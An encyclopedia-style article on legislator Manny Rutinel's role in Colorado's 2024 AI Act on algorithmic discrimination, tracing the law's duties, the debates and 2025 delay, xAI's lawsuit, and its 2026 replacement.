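# Manny Rutinel and the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act

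## Rutinel and the passage of the 2024 Act

Manny Rutinel is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who helped pass the first broad state law in the United States on discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Colorado Senate Bill 24-205, or the Colorado AI Act, set rules for companies that build AI systems or use them to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Rutinel was one of its two prime sponsors in the Colorado House of Representatives, responsible for presenting the bill and proposing amendments there. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act, with reservations, on May 17, 2024. Its requirements never took effect because the legislature first delayed them and then replaced the Act in May 2026. In November 2026, voters in Colorado's 8th district elected Rutinel to Congress.

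Rutinel was born in Los Angeles in 1994, spent his early childhood in the Dominican Republic and went to school in Florida. He studied economics and microbiology at the University of Florida, then took a master's degree in applied economics at Johns Hopkins and a law degree at Yale. He worked as an economist for the US Army Corps of Engineers from 2016 to 2018 and, after law school, as an attorney at Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. In 2021 he became head of the climate nonprofit Climate Refarm. In October 2023, a Democratic vacancy committee in Adams County chose him, by 23 votes to 5, to fill an empty seat in the state House. The AI bill was one of 18 he carried as a prime sponsor in his first year, and he had been a legislator for less than seven months when it reached the House.

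### What the Act required

The 2024 Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, dealt with decisions about people, not with deepfakes or fraud, which Colorado addressed in other laws. It defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident received something, or at what cost and on what terms, in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A high-risk system was an AI system that made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making it. "Substantial factor" was defined broadly. The system's output had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, so a score that a human manager read before deciding could qualify. Spreadsheets and calculators were exempt unless they made such a decision or were a substantial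 factor in one.

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait such as race, age, disability or limited English. Because the definition included impact, a system could discriminate without anyone intending it. A company did not commit algorithmic discrimination by testing its own system for bias, or by using one to widen its pool of applicants and increase diversity.

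The Act split its duties between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions about people. From February 1, 2026, both had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies could not easily know in advance whether they had met such a flexible standard, so the drafters added a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued a company that had followed the Act's procedures, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The law blog Byte Back described this as an incentive to reduce risks early.

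The procedures mostly required developers to disclose information. Developers had to give deployers a summary of the data used to train each system, a description of its known limits and foreseeable risks of discrimination, an account of how they had tested it, and instructions for monitoring it. They also had to post a public statement on the kinds of high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks.

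Deployers had more duties than developers. They needed a risk-management program, which the attorney general could measure against outside standards such as the framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, input data, outputs and performance measures, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps the company had taken against that risk. Deployers also had to notify the person affected before a decision. After an unfavorable decision, they had to provide an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Developers and deployers who learned that a system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

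Only the attorney general could enforce the Act; individuals could not sue under it, though they kept any claims they had under other laws. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defense if it found the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, fixed it, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms were considered compliant, as were banks under comparable supervision.

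### A rejected tenant

A few weeks before the bill passed, the federal housing department warned that software for selecting tenants can introduce bias, as Hammon noted in *Colorado Becomes First State in US to Regulate AI for Bias* (2024).

A property company with 200 employees might buy screening software from an outside firm, use it to turn applicants' credit, income and court records into a score, and reject anyone below a cutoff. A woman in Aurora who applies for an apartment could then fall below the cutoff because the software matched her with the eviction record of someone else with the same name.

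The software firm is the developer, so the 2024 Act required it to give the property company the documentation described above, including what it knew about harmful or inappropriate uses. If its own tests later showed that the score had probably disfavored disabled applicants unlawfully, the firm had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every landlord it knew was using the product.

The property company is the deployer. Before it decided on the woman's application, it had to tell her that an AI system would be a substantial factor in the decision, state the system's purpose, describe the system in plain language, and tell her how to contact the company. It also had to inform her of any right under Colorado privacy law to opt out of such profiling. Once it rejected her, it had to give her the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the score contributed, what type of data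 the software used, and where the data came from.

That last item would let her find the false eviction record. She could correct it and appeal, and a person would have to review the appeal if technically feasible. The company did not have to hold the apartment in the meantime, and she was not guaranteed to win. She could also complain to the attorney general.

The woman's own data could show a mistake in her file, but not that the software scored disabled applicants lower as a group. That evidence would be in the developer's tests and the landlord's impact assessment. The attorney general could demand those documents, but the Act exempted them from Colorado's open-records law, so she could not get them through a records request. She could still bring a claim under ordinary fair-housing law, but the Act would not help her.

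A landlord with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk-management program, the annual assessment and the public statement if it did not train the software on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and made any suitable assessment from the developer available to applicants. It still had to give applicants notice, reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal.

### From Rodriguez's draft to the House floor

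Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, drafted the law alongside a sister bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led a working group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states. According to Byte Back, the group met seven times, starting in the summer of 2023, and the two senators then coordinated their texts so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Rodriguez introduced his version on April 10, 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as introduced, lists no House sponsor.

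Two weeks later the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 3 votes to 2, on party lines. Business groups and state agencies complained of vague definitions and a rushed schedule, and some wanted a task force instead. Rodriguez answered that the attorney general's rulemaking would settle the details, as it had for the state's privacy law. He told the committee he wanted to "build a chassis for common-sense base regulations," according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). He did agree to narrow the bill. The original version had also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many applications run, and had required companies to mark AI-generated images and video. The version the Senate passed, 23-11, on May 3 included neither provision.

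Connecticut's bill was already failing after its governor threatened a veto. Colorado's legislature had to adjourn on May 8, so Rutinel and Representative Brianna Titone, the other House prime sponsor, had less than a week to get a contested bill through the House, which had not yet held a hearing on it.

They presented it to the House Committee on State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs on the evening of May 4. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses, only one of whom supported the bill as it stood. Eleven asked for amendments, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state bankers' association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the governor's own technology office. Four opposed it, including the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state's labor federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, two groups that rarely agree on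 business regulation. The attorney general's department was neutral.

Titone explained an amendment on insurers, and Rutinel explained a longer one, L.006. Its text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment*, made these changes, apart from a small one to the wording on chatbots:

- Companies lost a broad exception for "confidential or proprietary information." They could still withhold trade secrets, and information that state or federal law protects from disclosure.
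- A deployer that withheld information had to tell the consumer and give its basis for doing so.
- Companies had 90 days to produce documents that the attorney general demanded, where the earlier text had set no deadline.
- Compliance with a federal agency's standards exempted a system only if those standards were about as strict as the Act, or stricter.
- A company that discovered its own violation could use that as a defense only if it also cured the violation.

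Every change on the list made the bill stricter for companies, and all of them remained in the signed Act. The change to the defense was probably the most important. Without it, a company could have found discrimination in its own system, left it in place, and still defended itself by showing that it had looked.

The committee adopted L.006 10-1 and then approved the bill 7-4, less than two hours after the hearing began. Rutinel made both motions, as well as the one on insurers. This is limited evidence of leadership, because he had a seat on the committee and Titone did not. The text of L.006 does not name a legislator, so he may have been presenting terms that others had negotiated.

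Two House floor amendments carry Rutinel's name, one expanding the bill's requirements and the other its exemptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* L.013 (2024) required developers to give deployers all other information they needed to comply. This helped deployers, who could hardly assess a product that its developer would not describe. *House Floor Amendment* L.011 (2024) extended the exemptions to entities under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the large mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

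The House passed the bill 41-22 on May 8, the last day of the session. Thirty-nine Democrats and two Republicans voted yes, and six Democrats and 16 Republicans voted no, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows 51 votes in favor, but that is the count for amendment L.014, which the House adopted 51-13 the same day, according to the official bill page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the bill again, 28-7. Fortune (2024) reported that of seven state bills that year against discrimination by AI, only Colorado's passed.

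Accounts of the law do not always credit Rutinel. The New Mexico Legislature's *Colorado's SB24-205*, a set of slides prepared for lawmakers there, names only Rodriguez and Titone as primary sponsors. It omits Rutinel, who was also a primary sponsor, but it is a fair guide to who designed the policy. Rodriguez chose the model and wrote the bill. Rutinel contributed in the last week, when he helped get it through the House and presented amendments that tightened it.

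### Rutinel's case and the first objections

Rutinel's fullest statement on the law is *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on his website, Manny for Colorado. In it, he warned that "racism, sexism, ableism, and other forms of discrimination from our past" could be "propagated into our future by hidden and powerful algorithms." His argument is that AI systems learn patterns from past data, so a hiring system built on an employer's old choices may repeat the employer's old prejudices, and that applicants have little chance to object because they seldom see the system at work. He argued that safeguards for workers, tenants and other consumers would address both problems while "allowing the technology to grow more safely and sustainably."

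He was more modest in an interview that June, saying in WRVO's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024) that the law was "a really significant and robust first step" and that "we still have a lot to do." He named no biased system in either statement. Titone came closer in the same article, citing hiring software that favored applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse. Rutinel also did not explain why regulation would help the technology grow. Titone argued in the press release that shoddy products damage trust in the whole industry and that common standards keep them out. That is plausible, but neither sponsor offered evidence for it.

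Critics had raised their main objections before Rutinel presented the bill. At the Senate hearing, Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican, pointed out that Colorado already had many laws against discrimination, whether by a person or by software. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, preferred to strengthen those civil rights laws. He testified that it is not always possible to determine who or what caused a discriminatory outcome, The Colorado Sun reported. Van Winkle was right about the law, and the Act's own definition of discrimination covers only *unlawful* treatment or impact. The Act added a way to find out about such discrimination. The tenant in Aurora could hardly bring a claim over a score she did not know existed. The difficulty Marshall described is a problem for the existing laws too, because a victim who cannot tell whether the landlord or the software firm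 is at fault will struggle to sue either. The Act gave each of them its own duties. But most of the information it would have produced about patterns of discrimination would have gone to the attorney general, and the Act did little to help victims bring private lawsuits, which some readers may consider the real gap.

Startup founders raised a different complaint, about open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. Eli Wood of Black Flag Design said that small firms build on these models and could be penalized for bias that came from the original model. The Gazette's *Colorado small businesses express worry about bill seeking to combat 'algorithmic discrimination'* reported his testimony and that of Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper AI, who considered the bill a de facto ban on leasing such models. Several founders said they would have to consider leaving Colorado. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.AI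 expected to lay off software developers to pay for lawyers.

These forecasts came from people with money at stake and concerned a draft that still regulated general-purpose models. Removing that section addressed part of the complaint, as did the wording of the duty, which covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks. But much of Wood's worry still applies, because the relief for firms with fewer than 50 employees covered only deployers. A three-person startup that adapted an open-source model and sold it for screening job applicants was a developer, with the same paperwork as a large company. IBM and Microsoft's support for the Connecticut bill is consistent with the founders' suspicion that big firms would carry the burden more easily.

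Organized labor opposed the bill as too weak. Kjersten Forseth, lobbying for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told senators that the bill relied on companies to report on themselves, left its definitions too open to enforce, and gave developers a presumption in their favor. In testimony quoted by The Sum & Substance, she called self-regulation in the name of innovation "simply a cloak with a dagger hidden in it." She opposed the bill again before Rutinel's committee on May 4.

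A month later Forseth appeared in the sponsors' press release, as an AFL-CIO consultant, praising "a framework that promotes equity and transparency." The amendments that Rutinel presented may have helped change her mind, since they limited what companies could hide and made them fix the problems they found. She did not give that reason, however, and people quoted in a press release are expected to be complimentary. The bill kept the feature she had attacked. Companies still tested their own systems, wrote their own assessments and reported their own violations, and the presumption remained in their favor. Much therefore depended on how strictly the attorney general enforced the law. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst, welcomed the bill in Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* but said it would need aggressive enforcement. Matt Scherer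 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose president also praised the law in the press release, told WRVO that unions and civil-society groups still doubted it had "enough teeth" to change what companies do. He himself was concerned that people harmed by an AI system had no specific right to sue.

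## The governor's reservations, the failed 2025 amendments and the delay

Unions and civil-society groups feared that the Act was too weak, while Governor Polis feared that it would do too much. He had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, and his administration had urged Rodriguez to set up a task force instead of passing regulations, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024) lists the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the US Chamber of Commerce among the groups that asked him for a veto. Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but sent legislators a letter explaining his "reservations."

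One of Polis's reservations concerned intent. He wrote, as quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent." He encouraged the legislature to reexamine the idea before the Act took effect. He overstated the contrast, because federal employment and housing law had for decades allowed claims against practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if no one meant harm. He had a stronger argument when he asked legislators to consider the effect of "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only," since a landlord who rejected the same tenants without using AI would have had none of the Act's duties.

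He also objected to the Act's cost. He wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" for every developer and deployer doing business in Colorado, with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He worried about its effect on an industry he considered important to the state.

Polis's third reservation was about states regulating AI at all. Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quotes his argument that a patchwork of state rules discourages innovation and competition, and that the federal government is better placed to protect consumers from discrimination by AI. He wanted federal preemption, a national law that would displace the states' own, but he justified signing the Colorado bill partly as a way to further the national conversation.

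The governor asked legislators and companies to "fine tune the provisions" before February 2026. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that he also asked them to "significantly improve" the law. If Congress did not act, he wanted a second state bill based on evidence about how best to regulate the industry. He had already told reporters that the long wait before the Act took effect left "ample time" for improvements (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

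In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed a joint commitment to revise the law, which neither House sponsor signed. They proposed to cover only the riskiest systems, to regulate developers rather than smaller companies that use AI in software they buy, and to have the attorney general investigate complaints afterward instead of requiring disclosure in advance. They also wanted the consumer's right of appeal to mean an appeal to the attorney general. These changes would have removed most of the Act's benefit for the tenant in Aurora, who would have had to persuade the attorney general's office to investigate.

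### The task force

The Colorado General Assembly had also created a formal place to negotiate. Its *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) replaced an older task force on facial recognition with a 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Legislative leaders of both parties chose 18 members and the governor chose six. The attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees, held the other two seats. The law reserved places for labor, civil-liberties and disability groups, for developers and deployers, and for schools, police, health care and finance. The members were to make recommendations by February 1, 2025, on matters ranging from the definition of an AI system to how to measure discrimination.

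Rutinel was one of the bill's House sponsors but did not sit on the task force. Rodriguez chaired it, and Titone was vice chair. The other members included several people who had fought over the Act in 2024: Forseth, the labor lobbyist; Gedye and Scherer from the consumer side; Nordmark, the founder who had expected to lay off developers; and Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

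The Act's critics disagreed about whether it was too strict or too weak. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, had complained to Polis that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse," since they would not know whether discrimination had caused it. That was a fair reading of the Act, as the tenant in Aurora needed an appeal because of a mistaken eviction record, not discrimination. The association considered such appeals a burden, while the sponsors considered them a protection. Scherer told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak, the small-business exemption too broad and the trade-secret exemption open to abuse. He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for, given what he said were its origins in model legislation by a human-resources technology company. Workday, a company in that business,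 said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) groups the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement.

| State of agreement | Issues |
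|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | A handful of minor changes, which the members did not list |
| Agreement on the problem but not the solution | Which decisions count as consequential; the lists of exemptions; what developers must give deployers; when deployers must assess their systems |
| Agreement likely only as part of a larger bargain | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; when companies must inform the attorney general; deployers' risk-management programs |
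| Firm disagreement | The meaning of "substantial factor"; the duty of care; the small-business exemption; a chance to correct violations before enforcement; trade secrets; the right to appeal; the attorney general's rulemaking and possibly the start date |

The bottom row includes much of what gave the Act its force, along with the trade-secret exemption that Rutinel's amendment L.006 had left in place. On the central questions, the body recommended only further discussion. Byte Back reported that it had formed into two coalitions, industry and public-interest groups, which were still deeply divided at the final hearing.

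### The spring attempt

Near the end of the 2025 regular session, Rodriguez tried to settle the matter with Senate Bill 25-318, which would have dropped the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. The bill would also have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system in a way that violates an existing anti-discrimination law, which partly addressed Polis's complaint about a separate framework. It would have added exemptions for small companies and developers of open models. These large concessions did not produce a deal, and a Senate committee killed the bill at Rodriguez's request on May 5.

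Public-interest and industry groups wanted incompatible things. Consumer Reports and other public-interest groups wrote to legislators asking them to keep the rights to an explanation and a human appeal, and to go beyond the 2024 Act by prohibiting the sale or use of discriminatory systems. Industry groups wanted both changes to the Act and a delay. A last-minute attempt to postpone the Act also failed, and on May 19, after the session had ended, the Consumer Technology Association wrote to Polis asking for a delay until 2027. CTA (2025) argued that without a delay, companies would spend the rest of the year preparing to comply with a law that might change, using money that could have created jobs.

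That complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, and even a company with no objection to the Act's contents could make it. But a delay without a settlement prolongs the uncertainty. It also suits a company that would rather not comply at all, so the request is weak evidence of how willing the industry was to compromise.

### Six days in August

On August 6, 2025, Polis called a special session to close a $783 million budget gap that he attributed to new federal tax law. Colorado's constitution limits a special session to the subjects in the governor's call, and Polis included the AI Act. In his order, printed in the Colorado House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), he put the cost to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year and cited high costs for local governments and businesses. The agencies' cost was less than 1% of the gap, so the budget was hardly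 the main reason to act; the February deadline was more pressing. Polis asked legislators to make the Act simpler and cheaper and to consider giving companies more time. Rodriguez said repeatedly that he was unhappy to have AI on the agenda.

Legislators had four competing bills when the session opened on Thursday, August 21. Rodriguez's Senate Bill 25B-004, which Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon sponsored in the House, reduced the 2024 requirements but would still have made companies explain why an algorithm may have denied someone a job interview or insurance coverage. House Bill 25B-1008, from Democrats William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, started from existing consumer-protection law and would have delayed new rules until October 2026. Ron Weinberg, a Republican who had served on the task force, offered a bill that failed in its first committee. By the weekend, only Rodriguez's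 bill and House Bill 1008 remained under consideration, according to GoWest's *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*.

That Thursday, a Senate committee questioned a panel of skeptical technology executives, amended Rodriguez's bill four times and advanced it. On Friday the House Appropriations Committee approved an amended House Bill 1008, and on Saturday the full House postponed debate on it. Negotiations over Rodriguez's bill continued through the weekend. By Sunday night the Senate and its committees had adopted 12 amendments to it in four days, according to the list in FastDemocracy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

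On Sunday, August 24, the sponsors told colleagues that they had an agreement combining new consumer protections with cuts to the old requirements, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that consumer advocates and the technology industry appeared to be reaching a deal. Late that day, Rodriguez added an amendment that made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable and removed the bill's safe harbor, a provision shielding companies from liability. It is unclear whether any of the industry's negotiators had accepted this clause as part of the agreement. By Monday morning, the agreement had fallen through.

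Business groups, technology companies and public bodies opposed the new version, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Organizations of school boards and school executives said that schools could not afford to comply with the existing Act by February. Rodriguez lacked the votes in the Senate. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told senators. He replaced the bill's contents with a provision that only moved the start of the 2024 Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The bill kept its title, which included the phrase "increase transparency for algorithmic systems."

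The Senate passed the bill 32-2 that day. Titone took her name off it and voted against it in the House Appropriations Committee, which approved it 8-3 on Monday evening, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The House gave the bill preliminary approval the same night.

On Tuesday, August 26, the House passed the delay 48-14, with twelve Democrats and two Republicans voting no. The bill then had to return to the Senate because the House committee had removed a reference to spending from the bill's title. The Colorado Sun reports the Senate vote as 29-3, while The Sum & Substance reports 32-2. These are almost certainly separate votes, the first to pass the bill on Monday and the second to accept the House change on Tuesday, since FastDemocracy lists one Senate vote on each day. House Bill 1008 died when the session adjourned that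 afternoon, and Polis signed the delay on August 28.

### The dispute over joint liability

Under joint and several liability, a person who proves a loss can collect all of it from any one of the parties responsible. Suppose the tenant in Aurora won $10,000 because the screening score had discriminated against her. She could collect the full sum from the software firm, even if the landlord had caused most of the harm by misusing the product, and the firm would have to recover the landlord's share itself. This dealt with the difficulty of assigning blame that Marshall had raised in 2024 by leaving the companies, rather than the victim, to sort it out.

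Software makers had feared something like this from the start. Cerkovnik of Thumper AI told Colorado Newsline in 2024 that a customer might misuse a general-purpose tool and then try to hold his company liable. A developer can test its product and write instructions, but it cannot monitor every landlord who buys it. With joint liability and no safe harbor, a developer could have to pay for a customer's misuse even if it had taken care.

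Furman, of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, argued that the clause would have made Colorado the only state with such a system, raised legal risks for all businesses and reduced opportunities to develop AI. Technology executives predicted that AI development would move to other states. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions, considering leaving Colorado or rethinking plans to come.

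Furman was probably right that the clause was unique, though partly because no other state had a comparable law. The evidence on jobs is weaker. Singer named no companies in his examples, which concerned the Act as already passed. They support easing the law in some way but do not show how joint liability would have affected jobs.

Titone thought the companies were refusing responsibility altogether. She said they had called liability a "non-starter" in the talks, and she told the House committee, "They didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make." Other Democrats complained that the technology lobby was bullying the legislature. The companies' objection to joint liability was narrower than a refusal of all responsibility, because joint liability would have made them pay for other people's conduct as well as their own. But her criticism has force against the delay that the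 industry accepted instead, which left every company with no new duties for another five months. Furman thanked Rodriguez for the delay, and her statement offered no other way to divide responsibility.

Supporters of the delay said it would save the negotiations. Senator Jeff Bridges, a Democrat, saw more progress in two and a half days of talks than in the previous two and a half years. Rodriguez defended the principle of liability in his floor speech but thought a longer negotiation was more likely to succeed. GoWest wrote that all sides "begrudgingly agreed" to the delay, which is hard to reconcile with Titone's withdrawal and 12 House Democrats' votes against it.

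### Rutinel's votes

Rutinel was much less prominent in these fights than Titone, who was vice chair of the task force and a sponsor of Rodriguez's bill in August. He held neither role, and The Sum & Substance and The Colorado Sun do not quote him in their accounts of the collapse.

According to the journal of the Colorado House of Representatives, Rutinel joined every other Democrat on Sunday in giving House Bill 1008 preliminary approval. On Monday night he voted to advance Rodriguez's bill, which by then only delayed the act, while Titone voted no. On Tuesday he voted against it on final passage. The Monday vote did not commit members to supporting the bill on final passage, and most of the other Democrats who opposed it on Tuesday had also voted to advance it.

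In the final vote, which is the better guide to his position, he sided with Titone. The legislature was not due to return until January 14, 2026, so if the delay had failed, legislators would have had 18 days to change the 2024 Act before it took effect as written.

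## Federal pressure and the 2026 replacement law

The delay gave Colorado legislators until June 30, 2026, to decide what the 2024 Act should require. Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Federal pressure began in Congress with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which divided Colorado's leaders. Polis publicly supported it, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The US Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025.

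President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful law, on the theory that the ban might make AI models produce false results. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the threat to Colorado's law depended on the courts.

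### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 Act. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company said that the Act would cover its chatbot, Grok, because employers can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. It made four main arguments:

- **Free speech.** Grok's answers are xAI's speech, and a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force the company to change them to suit the state's views on race.
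- **Interstate commerce.** The Act protected Colorado residents wherever a company built or used its system, so it regulated business outside the state. xAI has no offices in Colorado.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too unclear, and the attorney general could decide what they meant.
- **Equal protection.** The Act prohibited some discrimination but allowed discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

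The free-speech argument is weak for a tenant-screening score, because such a score is hardly an opinion. It is stronger for a general-purpose model, because retraining the model to screen résumés differently may also change how it answers questions about history. On equal protection, the complaint's opening summary leaves out an important limit on the exemption, which applied to widening a pool of applicants or customers, not to choosing among them by race.

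The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued only that the law violated equal protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) quotes the department's reasoning that companies had to watch for unequal results, that some are inevitable, and that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove them. In a statement, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology."

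The Act covered only *unlawful* differences, and a company could leave lawful ones alone. But a company cannot always predict which differences a court will find unlawful, so equalizing results may look safest. Existing employment and housing laws create the same incentive. If the department's argument succeeded, it could therefore threaten much more than Colorado's AI rules.

Some of the strongest material in xAI's complaint came from Colorado's own officials. The complaint quotes Polis's signing letter and Weiser's August 2025 remark that the law was "really problematic." It also cites a May 2025 letter in which Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, two of Colorado's US representatives and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027.

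Weiser joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to suspend the case and temporarily stop enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing anyone, not just xAI, for violations of the 2024 Act, or of a replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

xAI had not filed that request when the Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket, on November 16, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), calculated a deadline of June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the replacement. The order's wording fits better with a deadline four weeks after the attorney general adopts final rules, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*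 also ties the deadline to action by the attorney general. On that reading, xAI could wait until late January 2027 if the rules are final on January 1. The replacement law would then take effect while the attorney general was still barred from enforcing it, and he could not go back later and penalize violations from that period.

The new law does not define algorithmic discrimination or exempt efforts to increase diversity, and EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of the claims in xAI's suit moot. xAI would have to amend its complaint to challenge what remains.

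### Senate Bill 26-189

The replacement came from a group that Polis convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group included business representatives and consumer advocates, and its meetings were not fully public. It released a draft in March 2026. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports only one significant difference between that draft and Senate Bill 26-189, which Rodriguez introduced on May 1. The draft gave companies up to 90 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could act, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The bill shortened this period to 60 days and set it to end in 2030.

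The bill's prime sponsors were Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman in the Senate, and Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon in the House. The Senate passed it 34-1 on May 7. The House passed an amended version 57-6 on May 9, a far wider margin than the 2024 Act received there. The Senate accepted the changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

Rutinel was not a prime sponsor this time, but the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists him and Titone among the House co-sponsors. He therefore very probably voted for it, although the official bill page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), gives vote totals without names. Nine months earlier he had voted against delaying the 2024 Act. By May 2026, however, Weiser had agreed not to enforce that Act, so keeping it would have done little to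 help tenants or job applicants in the near future.

### What the new law keeps

The 2026 replacement law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning tools that process personal data and produce outputs, such as scores or rankings, used in decisions about people. The law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. This test is close to the 2024 one, but the law makes larger changes to what companies have to do.

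| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, at least once a year | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Removed |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, training data, limits, risks of discrimination, testing | Uses, categories of training data, known limits and risks |
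| Notice before a decision | Notice to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
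| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Deployers kept their impact assessments | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years |

The top rows of the table concerned prevention. The 2024 Act required a company to look for discrimination before anyone complained, while the new law mainly requires it to tell people that it used a tool and to respond if they object.

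The 2026 law weakens the right to human review by changing the standard from "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable," which gives companies more room to refuse because of cost. But it strengthens the reviews that companies do provide. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and may not simply defer to the software.

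The new law also settles the 2025 dispute over liability, largely in the developers' favor. If a court finds that an AI-assisted decision broke Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, it divides fault between developer and deployer according to their conduct. The law creates no new joint liability, and a developer is not liable under this provision if the deployer used the product in a way the developer did not intend or market. But the law voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other, so a software firm cannot make a landlord pay for the firm's violations.

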